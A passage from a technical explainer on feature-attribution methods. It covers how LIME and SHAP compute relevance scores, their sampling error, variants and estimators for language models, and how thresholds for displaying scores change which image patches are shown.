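It is less clear how many copies are enough. The guarantee that Garreau and Mardaoui prove for images requires a number of copies that grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and with the factor exp(4/ν²). At the default width, ν = 0.25, that factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. The theorem shows that the scores eventually settle, but not whether 1,000 copies are enough. The evidence for that comes from experiments, such as those on handwritten digits.

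There is no simple formula for LIME's scores on real image networks, but Garreau and Mardaoui found an approximation based on integrated gradients. This method scores each pixel by adding up how strongly the output responds to it while the image gradually changes into a reference image. If the model responds smoothly to its input, adding the pixel scores within each patch should give roughly LIME's scores. The researchers compared the five highest-scoring patches under both methods, dividing the number of shared patches by the number of distinct patches across the two lists. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with a single hidden layer but only 0.35 for InceptionV3, where two or three of the five patches typically matched. Random choices would give about 0.05. The approximation is therefore very good for simple networks but rather loose for the kind of network that people usually want to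 explain. It fails completely for random forests, because their output doesn't respond to tiny changes in the input.

### When an important unit gets a score of zero

*Explaining the Explainer* examines the easiest case, where the trained model is itself linear. The researchers simplified LIME by dropping the penalty and measuring distance between the actual values rather than the ranges. They proved that each column's score is proportional to the model's slope for that column, so columns with no influence get zero. But the constant of proportionality varies between columns. For the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight further unused columns, LIME gave the first two columns scores of 11.4 and −4.1, although both matter equally to the model. When the researchers reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second column's score fell to zero while the first column's stayed nonzero.

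This happens because the score compares copies inside the input's range with copies outside it. The kernel pulls the centre of the weighted copies from the column's mean μ towards the input's value x. If s is the column's standard deviation, the centre lies at

$$m = \frac{\nu^2\mu + s^2x}{\nu^2 + s^2}$$

When m is at the middle of the range, the average value inside the range equals the average value outside it. A linear model then gives the same average output for both groups, so the column gets a score of zero however steep its slope is. For example, if a column has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an input value of 0.5 falls in the second-highest quarter of the data, which lies between 0 and about 0.67. The middle of this range is about 0.34, and the score is zero at a kernel width of about 0.70. The score has the opposite sign to the model's slope with a narrower kernel and the same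 sign with a wider one. This reversal occurs in a model with no interactions, whereas the reversal in the sickness score needed two interacting symptoms.

The standard software measures distance by ranges, so this calculation doesn't directly apply to it. Garreau and von Luxburg show that a score can still cancel out to zero at certain widths of the software's own kernel.

In images, Garreau and Mardaoui found that the kernel width makes no difference if the model is linear. The score of patch j is then

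$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u)$$

where Jⱼ is the set of pixels in the patch, λᵤ is the model's weight for pixel u, ξᵤ is the pixel's value and ξ̄ᵤ is the value of its stand-in. A score can vanish here too. Consider a model that simply measures the average brightness of a photograph, so that every λᵤ is the same. With LIME's default stand-in, the patch's mean colour, the differences add up to zero. Every patch therefore gets a score of zero, even though every pixel affects the output. More copies or another kernel wouldn't help, but a black stand-in would.

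LIME can also fail on the shape detector, which outputs 1 only if all the pixels of a shape are bright. If one pixel of the shape is dark in the original image and LIME uses black stand-ins, the detector outputs 0 for every copy, so every score is 0. LIME then can't show which patch would have to change for the detector to output 1. If all the pixels of the shape are bright but one lies in a neighbouring patch, that patch gets the same score as the patch containing the rest of the shape.

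### Why repeated runs differ

LIME tries only a small random sample of the possible combinations, so a new run uses different copies and gives somewhat different scores. If all 1,000 copies count equally and the surrogate typically misses the model's output by 0.2, each score has a standard error of about 2 × 0.2/√1,000, or 0.013. Two patches whose true scores are 0.06 and 0.05 would then be ranked in the wrong order in more than a quarter of runs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many copies. Selecting K units makes the variation more visible, because a tiny difference in scores can decide which unit takes the last place in the explanation.

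Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that the kernel makes LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". The kernel stops distant copies from dominating the fit, but it can't make up for a small sample. A narrow kernel adds to the noise because only a few copies have much influence.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song et al., 2019) measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs by running it 100 times on the same input and counting how often it selected each feature. One test used a text classifier that separated messages about electronics from those about cryptography with 92% accuracy. LIME consistently selected the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" for one message, but mostly uninformative words for another.

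They also generated data with eight features, using a decision tree to divide the inputs into six regions. In each region, a different set of three features determined the label. When they explained a random forest trained on the data, LIME often selected the features that separated the regions instead of those that determined the label within them. In one region, LIME selected the three local features when the researchers drew the copies ten times closer to the input. This is reasonable evidence that the sampling distance affects which features LIME finds. The evidence that the original explanations were wrong is weaker, because the researchers compared them with the rule behind the data, and the forest may have learned something else.

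Consistent scores can also be misleading, because agreement between runs only rules out sampling noise. In the sickness example, where LIME uses all four combinations, every run at a given width gives exactly the same score, but that score can be +1 at one width and −3 at another. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. LIME repeatedly selected the same five features over 50 runs, including race and age, and the researchers considered the explanations trustworthy partly for this reason.

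To check an explanation, a user can run LIME perhaps 20 or 50 times, changing only the random seed. A useful report gives each unit's average score, the spread of its scores and the share of runs in which it was among the top K. The rank correlation between runs measures how well the full orderings agree. If they agree poorly, the usual first step is to draw more copies or use fewer units. A separate set of runs with different kernel widths would reveal changes of sign like the one in the sickness example.

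The report should also include how well the surrogate fits. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that if the trained model is strongly non-linear near the input, no faithful linear explanation may exist, and they suggested showing users an estimate of the fit. The R version returns R² for each explanation, along with the surrogate's and the trained model's predictions for the original input. A low R² is a good reason for doubt, as with the +1 for fever, where the surrogate reproduced only 11% of the variation. A high R² is harder to interpret because it can result from a kernel so narrow that the surrogate has very little to fit. *Explaining the Explainer* also shows that the surrogate's prediction for the input is generally wrong even when the trained model is linear, and more copies don't remove this error.

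### Variants of LIME

The survey by Knab and colleagues lists 48 variants of LIME and sorts them by the faults they address. A variant can address more than one fault.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Examples of a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | The copies don't represent the model's behaviour near the input | LSLIME samples around the nearest point where the prediction changes; QLIME fits a quadratic surrogate |
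| Fidelity | The surrogate doesn't match the model | LIMEtree fits regression trees; MPS-LIME removes connected groups of superpixels |
| Interpretability | People can't easily use the result | Anchors produces rules, such as "not bad" indicating a positive review |
| Stability | Explanations change between runs or after small changes to the input | S-LIME, DLIME and BayLIME |
| Efficiency | Explanations take too long | AttentionLIME uses a language model's attention weights to decide which words to vary |

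By this count, 20 of the 48 variants deal with stability, and they do so in different ways. S-LIME doesn't fix the number of copies in advance. It estimates how many it needs for a stable explanation while it selects units with a version of the Lasso. This addresses the cause of the variation, at the price of more calls to the trained model when several units have similar scores. (A variant called s-LIME, with a small s, is a different method that changes where the copies come from.)

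DLIME groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the input and fits the surrogate to examples from that cluster instead of random samples. Repeated runs are then much less likely to differ, but the method needs access to suitable data, and the explanation depends on the clusters.

BayLIME, which is separate from the similarly named BayesLIME, uses Bayesian linear regression for the surrogate. This gives a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. If the ranges for two patches overlap, for example, a user could see that their order means little. BayLIME can also start from prior beliefs about the weights, perhaps taken from another explanation method. A strong prior makes repeated runs agree because it reduces the influence of the random copies, but if the prior is wrong, the explanation can be wrong even when the runs agree.

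These three methods leave open which kernel width to use. OptiLIME chooses the width automatically by balancing stability against the fit of the surrogate. In the sickness example, all widths are equally stable, so OptiLIME would choose by fit alone. R² is highest for the narrowest kernel, which gives a score close to −3. That score suits someone who wants to know what would happen if this patient had no fever, but not someone who wants an average over patients with and without a cough. An automatic rule can't determine which of the two a user wants.

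It is also hard to say which variants work best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of them, and many of the papers compare their method only with the original LIME. Papers that include another variant often choose S-LIME or BayLIME, because the code for both is available.

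## Computing relevance scores with SHAP

SHAP starts with every unit removed, puts the units back one at a time, and credits each unit with the resulting change in the model's output. That change can depend on which units are already back, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. This average is the unit's Shapley value. Unlike LIME, SHAP has no kernel width to choose.

### The average over orders of arrival

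Let v(S) be the model's output when the units in the set S keep their original content and stand-ins replace all the others. For M units, the score of unit i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^R)\big]$$

where R runs through all M! orders, and Sᵢᴿ contains the units that come before i in the order R. Many orders have the same units before i. The members of a set S can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the units after i in (M − |S| − 1)! orders, so the formula becomes

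$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where N is the set of all units. These weights give every set size the same total influence. With ten units, the single case in which unit i arrives first has a weight of 1/10, and the 126 sets that put exactly four units before it share another 1/10.

The sickness score has only two orders, fever first or cough first, so fever's score is

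$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(5-0) + (2-5)\big] = 1$$

Cough gets the same score by the same calculation. The base value is 0, and 0 + 1 + 1 gives the model's output of 2. However, fever doesn't change the output by 1 in any combination. Curing this patient's fever would raise the output from 2 to 5, not lower it by 1 as the score of +1 might suggest.

LIME also gave each symptom +1 when its kernel was infinitely wide, although its surrogate then produced 4 for this patient. At that width, LIME gives every combination equal influence, while SHAP gives every set size equal influence. This makes no difference to the scores with two units, but it does with more. For example, if the shape detector's shape covers four patches, the output changes from 0 to 1 when the last of the four is added, whatever the order. Each patch is the last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets a score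 of 1/4, compared with 1/8 under LIME. A threshold of 0.2 would show the whole shape with SHAP and none of it with LIME. If the shape covered six patches, SHAP's scores would fall to 1/6 and the same threshold would hide the shape.

### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Lundberg and Lee justify the use of Shapley values with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the scores add up to the model's output for the original input.
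- Missingness: a unit that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a unit's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, the unit's score does not fall.

Missingness has little practical effect because the original input usually contains all of its units. According to the theorem in the SHAP paper, only one set of scores of the additive form has all three properties, so any other additive method violates local accuracy or consistency.

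The theorem is false as stated. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that it also needs symmetry, meaning that two units with the same effect in every combination get the same score. Lundberg and Lee had listed symmetry among their assumptions in 2016, but a year later they claimed that it followed from consistency. It doesn't. For example, a rule that always adds fever first and cough second gives fever 5 and cough −3, which add up to 2. Each score is a single effect, so it can't fall when that effect grows. The rule therefore has all three properties, but its scores depend on an arbitrary order. Requiring symmetry excludes this rule, and van Batenburg proves that the theorem then holds.

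An older version of the theorem uses different properties and has a short proof, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) outlines. It requires that a unit with no effect gets zero, that the names of the units don't matter, that the scores account for the whole change from the base value, and that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. Suppose a detector outputs 1 only when every unit in a set T is present. Units outside T must get zero, and those in T must get equal scores that add up to 1, so each gets 1/|T|. Apart from a constant, any table of outputs is a weighted sum of such detectors, so these properties determine the scores in every other case too. The sickness score, for example, is 5 for fever, plus 5 for cough, minus 8 if both are present. Fever's score is 5 minus half of 8, which is again 1.

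The theorem proves that once the output v(S) is fixed for every combination, these rules allow only one division of the credit. It doesn't prove that v was the right quantity to divide, or that one number per unit describes the model well. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several methods that all use the Shapley formula but define v differently, for example by retraining the model without some columns or by averaging over different stand-ins. They argue that the results differ so much that the uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

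### Kernel SHAP

Since M units have 2ᴹ combinations, usually too many to try, Kernel SHAP estimates the scores with the same kind of regression as LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression gives exactly the Shapley values if it covers all combinations, has no penalty and uses the kernel

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where |z'| is the number of units that a copy keeps. In practice, Kernel SHAP fits the surrogate to a sample of combinations, with the output for each one averaged over the background data.

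When a copy keeps no units or all of them, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The surrogate therefore has to match the model's output exactly on these two copies, so φ₀ must equal the base value and the scores must add up to the model's output on the full input minus the base value. A program can't calculate with infinite weights, so it sets φ₀ to the base value and writes one score as that difference minus the other scores, which leaves M − 1 unknowns for the regression.

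Between the empty copy and the complete one, the kernel is symmetric. With ten units, a copy that keeps one unit has a weight of 0.1, the same as a copy that keeps nine, and each copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's kernel, by contrast, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. SHAP is local because it explains a single prediction, but it doesn't concentrate on inputs similar to the original.

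In the sickness example, each input with one symptom has a weight of 1/(2 · 1 · 1) = 1/2. The constant is 0 and the two scores must add up to 2, so if fever's score is φ, cough's is 2 − φ. The regression has to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(5-\phi)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(5-(2-\phi)\big)^2$$

The derivative is 2φ − 2, so φ = 1, and cough also gets 1.

This surrogate is exact for a patient with both symptoms or neither, but for a patient with one symptom it gives 1 where the model gives 5. If all four combinations count equally, R² is −0.78, so the surrogate does worse than always predicting the average output. The low R² shows that a sum of separate effects describes this model badly. It doesn't indicate a calculation error, because the scores are still the exact Shapley values.

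### Tree SHAP and Deep SHAP

A program with access to the model's structure can often avoid sampling combinations. In the simplest case, a linear model with independently drawn stand-ins, a column's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

Tree SHAP does the equivalent for decision trees and for sums of trees, such as random forests. A tree's output is the value of one leaf, and only the columns tested on the way to a leaf affect whether an input reaches it. Tree SHAP can therefore calculate the contribution of each leaf separately and add the results, which is much faster than trying every combination of columns.

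The original version doesn't need background data. When a tree splits on a removed column, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each one. Suppose a tree splits on income, with 60% of the examples going to a leaf with the value 0.2 and 40% to a leaf with the value 0.7. Without income, the output is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4. Further down a tree, the shares refer only to examples that reached that point, so they reflect some of the links between columns and miss others. As a result, two trees that give identical outputs can produce different scores if they split on related columns in a different order. Sundararajan and Najmi found it unclear what distribution the method assumes for the columns, and Lundberg told them by email that the columns follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

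Deep SHAP, a method for neural networks, builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares an input with a reference input. Shapley values are easy to calculate exactly for some of the small steps that make up a network, including weighted sums and functions of a single number. Deep SHAP divides each of these values by the change in the corresponding input to get a multiplier, the change in output per unit of change in input. It then multiplies the multipliers along each path from the network's output back to its inputs, much like the chain rule in calculus.

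Deep SHAP assumes that the inputs are independent and treats the network as approximately linear between the reference and the input, so its scores can differ from the exact Shapley values. Suppose a small network computes h = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 and outputs h if h is positive and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). From the reference to the input, h rises from −1 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the multiplier of the last step is 2/3. Deep SHAP gives x₁ a score of 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 and x₂ a score of 0.67. The exact scores are 1.5 and 0.5, because x₁ alone gives an output of 1, x₂ alone gives 0 and both give 2. Both pairs of scores add up to 2, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the error.

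### Independent or conditional stand-ins

The word "removed" hides a choice that can change SHAP's scores even if every calculation is exact. A program can draw the stand-ins independently of the units that remain, or it can draw only values that fit with them:

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here x_S contains the known values and X_S̄ contains the random stand-ins for the rest. Researchers also call the independent version "marginal" or "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional average, but it is hard to compute, so Kernel SHAP approximates it with the independent average.

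In a simple example, the model f = x₁ ignores a second column, x₂, which is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Both columns have a mean of 0, for instance because they are +1 and −1 equally often, and both are 1 in the input to explain.

| Known values | Output with independent stand-ins | Output with conditional stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

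The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. Independent drawing picks x₁ at random, which gives 0 on average. Conditional drawing always sets x₁ to 1 because x₂ is a copy of it. Independent drawing therefore gives x₁ a score of ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1 and x₂ a score of 0, while conditional drawing gives each a score of ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = ½.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use almost the same example to argue for independent drawing. They distinguish the properties of a person or object from the numbers entered into the model. A person's properties may influence each other, but only the entered numbers cause the model's output. To find the effect of one number, a researcher would set it by hand and leave the others as they usually are. Doing so breaks the number's connection with the other columns, as independent drawing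 does. They think SHAP's software was right but its theoretical justification was wrong, and that attempts to "improve" the software with conditional stand-ins were a mistake. They add that the tree program in the SHAP software has since changed in line with this view.

In one of those attempts, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) extended Kernel SHAP to columns that depend on each other. They warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. But they measure accuracy against the conditional definition, so their results can't show which definition is right. A better argument for conditional drawing is that independent drawing can give the model unfamiliar inputs, including impossible ones such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

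Conditional drawing is also difficult in practice because it requires estimating which values go together. The obvious method is to average the model's outputs over the data rows that match the known values. But if the columns are continuous, often no other row matches even one of those values. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the first column added then gets the entire difference from the base value, whatever the model does, and averaging over all orders gives every column the same score. They tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients with a linear model that used three of the ten columns. The seven unused columns also got nonzero scores, and adding tiny random noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Counting nearby rows as matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how near a row has to be. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to take all stand-ins from one reference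 input, which gives unused columns a score of zero but requires the user to choose the reference.

The two sides also disagree about whether a nonzero score for an unused column is an error. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that must not use a certain column, for fairness, where a conditional score could wrongly suggest that it does. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, see a possible benefit in the same behaviour. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years without using body mass index, which still received nonzero conditional scores because it is correlated with columns in the model. Such scores could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute through other columns, although the researchers note that a simple correlation analysis could do so as well.

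Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. The researchers ranked each applicant's columns by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking used the independent scores. This is expected, because for a linear model the independent score is exactly the change from setting a column to its average. Still, the result confirms that these scores show what would change this particular model's output.

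The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The goal was to identify those 40 genes. The researchers trained a Lasso model, which tends to use one gene from a group of correlated genes and ignore the others. Conditional scores spread the credit over the whole group and identified more of the 40 genes than independent scores did. However, independent scores also spread the credit when the researchers replaced the Lasso with Elastic Net, a related model that tends to use correlated genes together. Someone who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of switching to conditional scores.

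Independent drawing is the better choice for a picture meant to show which parts of an input a model uses, even though it produces unrealistic inputs. Chen and colleagues also recommend it for most explanations of a model.

A third approach uses knowledge of what causes what. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) counts a column's total effect, including its effect through other columns. In the example with the copy, if x₁ causes x₂, changing x₂ by hand has no effect on x₁, so the scores are 1 and 0. If x₂ causes x₁, changing x₂ also changes x₁ and therefore the output, so each column gets ½. This method can separate a column's direct and indirect effects, but it needs causal knowledge that the data alone usually can't provide.

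### Cost and sampling error

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used an older alternative to Kernel SHAP's regression. They sampled random orders in which to add the parts of the input, and averaged how much each part changed the model's output. As with LIME, halving the error takes four times as many samples.

In the sickness example, fever's effect is +5 in half of the orders and −3 in the other half, so its true score is 1 and the standard deviation is 4. With 16 random orders, the standard error is 4/√16 = 1, and about one run in ten would give fever a negative score. With 1,600 orders, the standard error is 0.1.

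A better choice of samples can remove this error completely. Suppose the program follows every random order with the same order in reverse. Fever comes first in one and second in the other, so every pair averages exactly ½(5 − 3) = 1. This works for any model whose units interact at most two at a time, because each unit comes before any other in exactly one of the two orders. Interactions among three or more units still leave some error. Kernel SHAP can similarly sample each combination together with its opposite, which keeps the units that the first removes. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains why this helps. Its method adds interaction terms to the regression, and the version with pairwise terms is equivalent to Kernel SHAP with paired samples.

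Regression also makes better use of each call to the model. According to *PolySHAP*, each output contributes to at most two scores when a program averages over orders, but to all of them in a regression. Lundberg and Lee compared the two approaches on two decision trees, one using 10 columns and the other 3 of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP needed fewer calls to reach similar accuracy, particularly with a penalty that favours scores of zero.

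Newer estimators improve on this. Leverage SHAP samples the combinations that most influence the regression. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes a method that first trains a substitute, for example a set of trees, to predict the model's outputs for different combinations. It then computes the substitute's Shapley values and uses sampling only to estimate how these differ from the real model's. The sampling error shrinks as the substitute gets more accurate. *PolySHAP* cites a 2025 benchmark in which the most accurate estimators were Leverage SHAP, Kernel SHAP, the sampling of orders and this method with trees.

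Another option is to leave out some combinations on purpose. Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues (2021), in *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation*, limit the size of the combinations or only combine columns that are related in the data. This saves time, but any interaction outside the chosen groups causes an error that more samples won't correct.

Kernel SHAP forces the scores to add up to the model's output whether it samples 50 combinations or 50,000, so users can easily overlook sampling error. Repeating the calculation with new random combinations, and separately with new background data, is more informative because it shows how much each one changes the scores. If the scores vary mainly with the background data, drawing more combinations for the same background won't make them stable.

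### Long inputs to language models

A prompt can contain thousands of words, and every altered copy requires another run of the language model. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used Kernel SHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affected the answers of five language models. The main experiment tested 200 combinations of adjectives on each of 285 questions, which took 57,000 calls per model. Follow-up experiments raised the total to about 1.4 million. Two hundred combinations are very few for estimating 100 scores, and according to the paper they are enough only for adjectives with large effects.

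Language also depends heavily on combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Scoring the words separately gives both "never" and "fails" a positive score, although the praise comes from the two words together. Earlier methods that score groups of units check every possible group up to a certain size, which limits them to about 20 units, while SPEX can handle about 1,000.

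SPEX writes the model's outputs as a sum over groups of units:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|T \cap S|}\,F(T)$$

This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. Each group T has a coefficient F(T), whose contribution changes sign whenever one member of the group is added or removed. SPEX assumes that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. It finds the large ones by choosing the altered copies with an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. The method can fail if many coefficients are large.

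Shapley values follow directly from the coefficients. The members of a group share its contribution to the change from the empty input to the full one. For a group with an even number of members, the sign is the same at both ends, so there is nothing to share. For a group with an odd number, the change is −2F(T), which gives

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T \ni i,\; |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

In the sickness example, the coefficient is −½ for each symptom on its own and −2 for the pair. Each symptom's score is therefore −2 × (−½) = 1. The coefficient of the pair is four times as large, but it does not affect the scores.

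Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of calls further with *ProxySPEX*. They found that when a large group of words matters to a language model, subgroups of those words usually matter too. Decision trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX runs the language model on random copies of the input, trains a set of trees to predict the outputs, and reads the coefficients from the trees. It used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n copies for an input with n units, which gives the ranges below.

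| Method and task | Units | Number of units | Model calls per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, effects of adjectives | Adjectives | 100 | 200 |
| SPEX | Words or sentences | Up to about 1,000 | About 38,000 for 1,000 units |
| ProxySPEX, film reviews and questions about paragraphs | Words | 256–512 | About 4,100–37,000 |
| ProxySPEX, questions about several articles | Sentences | 64–128 | About 770–7,200 |
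| ProxySPEX, images with captions | Image patches and words | 60–85 | About 710–4,400 |

According to Butler and colleagues, ProxySPEX matches SPEX's fit with about a tenth of the calls. With the same number of calls, its fit was roughly 15% to 25% better than that of a Lasso that scores units separately. They also report that SHAP had an R² below zero in the earlier SPEX experiments. Even exact Shapley values can have a negative R², as those of the sickness score do, because R² counts all combinations equally, whereas SHAP has to match the model exactly on the empty and full inputs. The result is therefore good evidence that separate scores can't predict how a language model responds to randomly masked text, but weaker evidence that SHAP estimated its own scores badly.

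Kang and colleagues also compared SHAP's and SPEX's explanations of a single mistake. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". This fits the researchers' suggestion that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, but they did not test that idea separately.

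These methods have still been tested on only a few tasks. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes this criticism of SPEX and also questions one of its tests, which compared the groups SPEX found with the evidence that people had marked as necessary for an answer. The annotations were a flat list, so they can't confirm that the model combined the items in the way SPEX describes.

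An alternative that takes less computation is to measure only how the output changes when each token is removed from the otherwise complete input. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents a method for estimating all of these effects. The number of model calls it needs depends on the permitted error and doesn't have to grow with the length of the text. This guarantee requires the model's output to be stable in a certain mathematical sense. The effects aren't Shapley values, because they leave out every combination in which more than one token is missing. For the patient with fever and cough, the effect of each symptom would be −3, whereas its Shapley value is +1.

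## Choosing the threshold

LIME and SHAP both return a list of scores, but neither provides a threshold. Zero is the only value with a fixed meaning, but it is a poor threshold for importance because sampling noise can give a small positive or negative score to a unit that has no effect on the model's output. K-LASSO leaves some units out, but the user still has to choose K.

### Ten scores under the common rules

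Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "Labrador", the base value is 0.10, and the photograph has ten patches of equal size with these scores:

0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, −0.02, −0.13

The positive scores add up to 0.95 and the negative ones to −0.15, which together give the difference of 0.80 between the base value and the output. The absolute values of the scores add up to 1.10. The last column of the table gives the share of this total that the picture leaves out.

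| Rule | Patches shown | Share left out |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of the patches | 1 | 73% |
| Highest scores until they cover 20% of the image | 2 | 53% |
| At least half the maximum score | 3 | 39% |
| Highest scores until they reach 80% of the positive sum | 4 | 30% |
| Five highest positive scores | 5 | 25% |
| Five largest magnitudes | 5, including −0.13 | 18% |
| Significant at 5% with Bonferroni correction | 6, including −0.13 | 13% |
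| At least 0.02, negative scores hidden | 8 | 14% |
| Significant at 5% without correction | 8, including −0.13 | 5% |

The two significance tests assume that each score has a standard error of 0.02. All nine rules are reasonable, and someone who sees only the finished picture can't tell which rule produced it.

Showing a fixed percentage of the units or of the image keeps the part shown the same size for every input. This is useful for comparing explanation methods, because a method can't do better by showing more. It works badly if the relevant part varies in size. A bird might fill 3% of one photograph and 60% of the next, and a rule that always shows 20% would be wrong for both. If the rule counts pixels but the scores belong to patches, the cut-off can also fall in the middle of a patch. All the pixels in a patch have the same score, so the program has to show the whole patch or none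 of it, and the part shown won't be exactly the intended size.

A threshold of half the maximum score works well if a few units clearly stand out, but it depends entirely on the highest score. If the top patch alone changed from 0.30 to 0.60, none of the other nine would be shown. The third patch in the example scores 0.15, exactly half the maximum, so a program that tests for "more than half" shows two patches and one that tests for "at least half" shows three. The rule also shows at least one patch whenever any score is positive, even if all the scores are noise.

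A rule based on a share of the total adapts the number of patches shown to the input. With a share of 80%, if one patch has a score of 0.80 and the rest have zero, the rule shows one patch. If all ten have 0.08, it shows eight, and which two it hides is arbitrary. The user also has to specify which total the share refers to. In the example, reaching 80% of the sum of the positive scores takes four patches, reaching 80% of the change in the output takes three, and reaching 80% of the summed magnitudes takes five.

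A fixed minimum score suits someone who knows what size of effect matters, such as a change of two percentage points in a probability. If no unit reaches the minimum, the picture is empty, which can be useful because it shows that no single unit has much effect. But the right minimum depends on the scale of the output. A rise in probability from 0.10 to 0.90 is a rise of about 4.4 in log-odds, another common scale for a classifier's output. A minimum of 0.02 is 2.5% of that change in probability but less than 0.5% of it in log-odds.

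### Negative scores

The five highest positive scores and the five largest magnitudes give sets that differ by one patch. The first set includes a patch scored 0.06, which the second replaces with a patch scored −0.13 that might contain a cat's face. The first set suits a user who wants to know what supported "Labrador", but a user who wants to know what the output depends on needs the second, because the cat patch has more than twice the effect of the 0.06 patch.

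The sum of the shown scores can also mislead if the negative ones are missing. The base value and the five highest positive scores add up to 0.93, more than the model's output of 0.90. The base value and the five scores with the largest magnitudes add up to 0.74. Neither sum is the model's output for a photograph with only those patches, which someone would have to measure separately.

The order of the steps can also change how many patches are shown. If a program removes the negative scores and then takes the top five, it shows five patches. If it first takes the five largest magnitudes and then hides the negative one, it shows only four and leaves out the patch that scored 0.06.

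### What the software does by default

In the Python version of LIME, the function `get_image_and_mask` turns a finished explanation into a picture and a mask. Its settings include the number of units and whether to keep only positive ones. Many people call it through other packages, which have their own defaults. DIANNA's *lime_image*, for example, allows ten features by default, keeps negative ones, and returns masks rather than scores. A user who wants the scores has to switch the masks off.

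According to R Documentation's *plot_image_explanation*, the R version of LIME shows patches whose absolute weight is at least 0.02, except those that count against the prediction. Another package for drawing LIME explanations, visualime, adds patches in descending order of weight until they cover 20% of the image.

If all ten patches in the example reach the drawing step, the R default of 0.02 shows eight and the visualime default of 20% shows two. Both defaults are set without reference to the photograph or the classifier. Because they differ, a paper that reports only "the default settings" leaves unclear which rule it used.

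### Selecting units before the fit

To reduce the number of units, a program can either fit the surrogate to all of them and hide some of the scores afterwards, or select units first and fit the surrogate only to those. Some packages do both. The visualime code, for example, selects patches, fits their weights, and applies the 20% rule when it draws the picture. The R version also selects before it draws, and R-universe's *Package 'lime'* lists several ways to select units. One fits a decision tree and only works if the number of units requested is a power of two, such as four or eight.

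Removing units after fitting the surrogate leaves the remaining scores unchanged. Selecting units before the fit can change their scores, because the scores may then include effects that belong to the excluded units. This doesn't happen if the classifier's output is exactly the base value plus the scores of whichever of the ten patches are present, all altered copies count equally, and the program keeps each patch independently with probability 1/2. The presence of one patch is then unrelated to the presence of another, so the selected patches keep their scores.

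The original LIME paper draws the number of patches at random first. If every number from none to all ten is equally likely, a copy that contains one patch probably contains many others, and the correlation between any two patches is 1/3. In a surrogate with K selected patches, each one then absorbs a fixed part of the scores left out:
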